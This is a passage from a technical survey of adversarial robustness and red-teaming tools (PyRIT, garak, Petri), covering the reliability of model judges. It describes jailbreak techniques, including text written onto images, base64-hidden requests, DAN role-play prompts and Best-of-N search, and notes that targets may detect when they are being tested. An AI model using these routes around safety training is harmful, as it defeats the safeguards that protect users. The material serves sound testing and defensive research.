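The version without the attack model scored 88.27% against PGD with an approximate gradient, and 71.09% against AutoAttack with gradients through the full process. The attacks and samples also differed, so the gradients may not explain the whole gap. The defence's own inventors reported all of these results, just as MimicDiffusion's inventors reported its 92%.

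### Certificates from a ready-made denoiser

Adding noise and removing it can also give a guarantee of robustness. Randomised smoothing certifies any classifier that does well on noisy inputs, but ordinary classifiers do badly on them. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of the classifier and treats the two as a single model. Earlier work trained a denoiser for this purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and paired it with an existing classifier.

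The main adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ to a picture at full strength, while a diffusion model expects a picture that has also shrunk. *Beyond Classification* (2025), which applies the method to tasks other than classification, gives the conversion:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own scale, $\bar\alpha_t$ must be 0.8, which is about step 145 of the 1,000-step schedule. The program adds the noise, multiplies the image by √0.8 (about 0.89), and uses the diffusion model to denoise it in one step. It then classifies the result. The voting and the certified radius work as in ordinary randomised smoothing.

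The theorem holds for any classifier, including one that contains a denoiser, so the proof remains valid even though an attacker may well be able to fool the denoiser on some runs. Checking the proof doesn't require calculating a gradient. Carlini and colleagues reported better certified robustness than any earlier defence, for *L*2 changes of up to 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

Those distances are short. The corners of the 8/255 box on CIFAR-10 are 1.74 from the original picture, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover most of the changes in DiffPure's tests. Kassis and colleagues also object that certification takes thousands of runs per picture, and that a change can be larger than the certified radius and still go unnoticed. *DiffSmooth* (2023) reduces the computation by classifying several slightly different copies of each denoised picture, since running the classifier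 takes much less computation than denoising again.

### Carrying purification over to speech

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which applies DiffPure's procedure to sound. It adds a little noise to a recording, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. DiffPure's diffusion model accepts only pictures of a fixed width and height, and recordings vary in length, so AudioPure uses one that works directly on the waveform.

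AudioPure only had to change the model of the data, and the classifier needed no adversarial training. This makes it similar to the shared core with domain modules described earlier, although training a diffusion model on sound is much more work than writing a list of synonyms. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers have also applied purification to 3D point clouds.

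Kassis and colleagues tested only pictures, but they expect speech purifiers to have the same weaknesses as DiffPure because their argument depends on the denoising process, not the type of data. Their code for calculating gradients should carry over to speech, but the low-frequency attack would need one-dimensional filters instead of two-dimensional ones. The limit on the attack would also need to change, since LPIPS measures visual similarity. A model of hearing like the one Qin and colleagues used would be a natural replacement.

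### Testing models that draw from text

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, which usually guides each denoising step. A tester can vary the prompt with the methods used for other text, such as synonyms and misspellings, and the same checks on meaning apply. The score is harder to design because many different pictures can satisfy a prompt for a dog, and there is no correct label to compare them with.

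Most large tests use a judge, another trained model that checks whether the picture matches the request or contains something the system should refuse to draw. The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose a model produces forbidden content in 1% of 10,000 pictures, and the judge flags 95% of these but also 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 forbidden pictures and 198 harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 2.93%, almost three times the true rate.

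If people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, the tester can correct for this. With *r* for the measured rate, *s* for the share of real failures the judge catches and *q* for its rate of false alarms, the true rate is

$$\frac{r - q}{s - q}$$

In the example, this gives 0.0093/0.93, or 1%. The correction works for a fixed set of requests but not for an adversarial search. A search for pictures that the judge reports as failures will favour pictures the judge gets wrong, so *q* will be higher among its results than in the random sample. People therefore have to look at the pictures the search returns.

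As with purifiers, the results depend on random noise. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, and the same request may fail with one seed and not another. If a request produces a forbidden picture once in 100 tries on average, someone who makes it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A useful report gives the failure rate for each request over many seeds, and records the seed and software settings of each failure so that a developer can reproduce it. At two seconds a picture, testing 1,000 requests with 20 seeds each takes about 11 hours.

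A white-box search for damaging requests also has to backpropagate through the judge and the whole denoising chain, which causes the same memory problem as an attack on DiffPure. One shortcut is to measure how well the network predicts the noise at a single noise level, which takes only one step. But this doesn't measure what the finished picture will show, so the tester still has to generate pictures to confirm any failure.

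A black-box test needs only requests, the resulting pictures and a judge to assess them. It doesn't have to deal with the chain of denoising steps, so it also works on image generators that don't use diffusion. It tests the complete product, including any filters on the request or the finished picture, but a developer can't tell from the results whether a fault lies in a filter, the text encoder or the denoiser.

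## Whether one red-teaming method works for text, images and speech

Many chatbots accept photographs and recordings as well as typed text, and most requests to them have no single correct answer. As with text-to-image models, a red team therefore needs a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model. With *p* for the prompt (whatever the user sends, in any medium), *f*(*p*) for the response, *c* for the setting in which people use the system and *J* for the judge's score, the search becomes

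$$\max_{p \in S} \; J(f(p),\, p,\, c)$$

The setting matters because the same response can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one language model that helps with creative writing and summarises patients' records. A detail the model invents is welcome in a story but could lead to the wrong treatment if it appears in a medical record.

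The search for prompts carries over fairly well from one medium to another. Most of the difficulty lies in the judge and the setting.

### Sending one request in several media

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework, when it had too many products to test by hand. Microsoft designed it as a set of parts that a tester can swap:

- Datasets supply prompts, such as a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, and templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training.
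- Converters change a prompt before it goes out. They can rephrase it, turn it into a Word document or lay its words over a picture, and a tester can chain several together.
- The target receives the result. It is usually a model, but it can also be a storage account where a planted file waits for another system to read it.
- Scorers judge the response.
- The attack component runs the exchange. It may send one message or hold a long conversation, using the scores to decide what to do next.

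A memory component stores the conversation so that the other parts can look up earlier messages.

A tester can test several media by keeping the request, the target and the scorer the same and changing only the converter. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this approach to find a serious weakness in a model that takes a picture and text together. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when they typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on the picture. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) found that one search procedure, with changes suited to each medium, could get past safeguards on text, images and audio. Its success rates are for 2024 models and are no guide to those for 2026 models.

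Testers rarely use gradient attacks such as PGD in this work. Most commercial systems don't provide the access these attacks require, and in the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, simple tricks often work just as well.

Converters still require some knowledge of the target. Larger models can often decode base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so a request hidden in base64 might work on them. A small model may not be able to decode it, in which case testing it this way would waste time. Converters also mostly move words into a new medium, so a converted text prompt is unlikely to reveal that a model misidentifies a pill in a photograph or misses the panic in a caller's voice. Someone has to collect pictures or recordings to test for those failures.

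### Probes and detectors in garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled *garak* on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and analyses the replies. Each of garak's probes sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, up to thousands in a run. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by translating them into another language and back. A harness selects which probes to run and which detectors check the responses. In the 2024 design, the target can be anything that returns text for an input, including a plain Python function.

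Some detectors are very simple. In one family of jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", and the detector searches the reply for strings such as "DAN" or "successfully jailbroken". It would miss a forbidden answer that contained none of these strings.

Another detector checks the names of software packages that a model recommends against PyPI, the public index of Python packages. If a package doesn't exist, an attacker could publish malicious code under its name for people to install. Writing this detector took knowledge of how programmers install software, but it can check each name with a lookup instead of relying on a judge's opinion. When an expert can define a harm by a fact that a program can check, a domain-specific scorer takes less compute and is more reliable than a general one.

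Techniques can move between the tools. Version 1.0.0 of PyRIT, released in July 2026, included some techniques that its developers had ported from garak, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

### Petri's auditor, target and judge

Most of garak's probes follow a fixed plan. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives the job of testing to an AI model, called the auditor, which adapts to what the target does. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the procedure with a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it:

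1. A tester writes a seed instruction in ordinary language. This one tells the auditor to play the user and seek support for irrational or destructive plans.
2. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions and a first message. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
3. The target replies. It sees only the messages and tools that the auditor has set up.
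4. The auditor sends another message or an invented result from a tool. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The target then forgets the abandoned branch, but the auditor remembers it.
5. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing the messages that support each score.

Anthropic released Petri with 111 seed instructions and 36 dimensions, and expects users to write their own.

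Rolling back a conversation can change the correct response, so the old problem of label preservation arises here too. Suppose the target urges the user to talk to someone before acting. In Meridian Labs' example, the auditor might then go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Helping could be the correct response to the new message. The judge also reads the abandoned branches, so it might mark the target down for ignoring warning signs that appeared only in those branches. Petri's judge also scores the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was and how well the auditor carried it out. Meridian Labs recommends checking those scores first, but the same judge produces them.

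Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, which could let a target detect that it is being tested. The auditor may also be unable to simulate situations that require specialised knowledge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* addresses this for coding agents by running the audit inside real agent software, with the agent's own instructions and tools. *Petri Bloom*, also from Meridian Labs, generates seed instructions and scoring dimensions from a description of a behaviour, so the user has less to write.

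All three tools separate a general procedure from domain knowledge, much like the shared core with domain modules in classifier testing:

| Tool | General part | Domain-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Attack component, memory, connections to targets | Prompts, converters for each medium, scoring instructions |
| garak | Harness, connections to targets, reports | Probes, detectors, some buffs |
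| Petri | Turn-taking, rollback, transcript | Seed instructions, scoring dimensions, Dish |

PyRIT also groups its domain-specific parts into packages. In Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a "scenario" combines attacks, prompts and scoring for one purpose, such as testing for harmful content. Petri's seeds are the easiest of these domain-specific parts for a non-programmer to write. But Petri's published examples don't cover images or speech, because the auditor and target exchange only text and tool results.

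### The threat model inside a tool

Red teams usually begin with a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses, the people who might trigger them and the harm that could follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that every red-teaming tool contains a threat model. The media and data that a tool supports determine what a team can try, and its scoring determines what counts as harm. For example, a tool might test whether a company's email assistant can be tricked into leaking confidential data. Passing that test is little evidence that the assistant wouldn't destroy files on its own while helping an honest employee.

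Of the 23 tools CSET examined, 18 could run tests on a target and five helped in other ways, such as by writing prompts. CSET distinguishes ready-made benchmarks, which are convenient but fixed, from harnesses, which let a team build its own test. It treats garak as a benchmark centred on prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. This description is rather narrow, because garak's 2024 version also had probes for false claims, malware and leaked training data. None of these probes would show a hospital whether its chatbot gives safe doses.

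Harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, can support many kinds of system because they leave teams to supply their own data and code. Petri runs on top of Inspect and uses seed instructions and scoring dimensions to define a threat model, which Inspect does not specify.

CSET also notes that teams without programmers have to use the threat models the developers provide. This is a problem for the general approach because a pharmacist may know which questions to ask but be unable to add them to the tool. A plain-language seed instruction helps with the questions, but someone still has to make sure the judge flags dangerous answers.

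### How often the judge is right

More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used AI models as judges, and CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the tools' documentation. Microsoft does publish some measurements of judge reliability for PyRIT. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), PyRIT at first looked for particular strings, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal, and later switched to language models. These judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful ones surrounded by polite disclaimers. Microsoft's red team and outside experts therefore spent months writing and grading several hundred examples to test the judges.

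Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives each judge's accuracy, its precision (the share of flagged responses that were real successes for the attacker) and its recall (the share of real successes that it flagged). The counts below follow from these published rates, which imply 395 responses, of which people judged 191 to be successes and 204 failures. All three judges use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer judges may do better.

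| How the judge decides | Successes found, of 191 | False alarms, of 204 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal is a success | 183 | 58 | 83.3 |
| Asks whether the attack met its goal | 134 | 17 | 81.3 |
| Asks the same, in another configuration | 105 | 16 | 74.2 |

The first two judges have similar accuracy but would produce very different estimates of a model's failure rate. If 5% of the model's responses were real failures and the judges made errors at the same rates as in this test, the estimate would be 32% with the first judge and 11% with the second. The correction for false alarms in the previous section would recover the 5% if those error rates held.

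Errors can also build up during a conversation. PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge returns "true". If the second judge had an independent 8.3% chance of a false alarm at every turn, PyRIT would record about 58% of ten-turn attacks as successes even against a model that never gives a harmful answer, by the same arithmetic as for repeated runs of DiffPure. Real errors probably aren't independent, and a flat refusal is easier to judge than a vague answer, so the true figure could be much lower. Testers should still read the final exchange before believing a high success rate.

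Agreement also varies with the subject. Microsoft asked GPT-4o to rate the severity of responses from 0 to 1 and compared its ratings with people's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Microsoft considers 0.8 strong and anything below 0.6 weak.

| Subject and judge | Average error | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
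| Violence, GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Violence, Azure content filter | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Software exploits, GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The scale has five severity levels, spaced 0.25 apart. GPT-4o was off by about two-thirds of a level on violence and by more than one level on exploits. Its exploit ratings also differed from people's in a consistent direction, so averaging over many responses wouldn't remove the error. However, the alpha of 0.49 is calculated from the model's and the human raters' scores together, so it would also be low if the people disagreed among themselves.

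The general model's scores for violence were closer to the human ratings than those from Azure's specialised content filter. The general model had an advantage because the human raters had used PyRIT's own scoring instructions. The filter was four times faster and always gave the same example the same score.

Language models are less consistent judges. When Anthropic had the same Petri judge score each transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic also saw slight signs of favouritism. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, all from OpenAI, as less misaligned than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to those of the other judges. To reduce such effects, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the scores over all 25 auditor-judge combinations.

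Anthropic advises users to compare models by their Petri scores and not to read much into the absolute values. garak likewise compares each model with a reference set of other models. Comparison removes errors that affect every model equally, but not a judge model's bias toward models from its own family.

The human labels need checking too. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests of detectors on labels supplied partly by people and partly by language models. A detector could score well on such a test by making the same mistakes as those models.

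### What specialists can see

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AI judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, and less well in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They argue that only specialists can judge those subjects accurately. They base this on their own operations and give no figures. Microsoft's results for violence and exploits fit the claim, but they cover one model and two subjects, and Song doesn't identify which graders were specialists in the subjects they graded.

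A direct test in medicine would have doctors and an AI judge score the same answers independently. It would also need to measure how closely the doctors agree with one another, because an AI judge is unlikely to agree with doctors more than they agree among themselves. Testing the search for attack prompts would require a separate experiment in which general testers and clinicians attack the same chatbot for the same number of hours.

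Specialists also help to define what counts as a failure. For conversations with distressed users, Bullwinkel and colleagues are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user. In the Nevada example, Meridian Labs' illustrative judge gives the target only 4 out of 10 for concern after it helps to plan the trip. A psychiatrist might well give a higher score, and guidelines like these could give the judge the reasons for it. Ideas of harm also differ between cultures. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, and it carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but a translated test still uses the original test's idea of what is harmful.

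Specialists' time is limited, so a team might use an AI judge to choose which responses they read. If 50 of 1,000 responses are real failures and the error rates match those in the table of GPT-4o judges, the judge that checks whether the attack met its goal would flag about 114 responses, including 35 of the failures. The specialists would never see the other 15. The judge that flags everything except refusals would miss only two failures, but the specialists would have to read about 318 responses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses would help reveal what the judge misses, though the sample has to be fairly large. With 15 failures among 886 unflagged responses, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in six.
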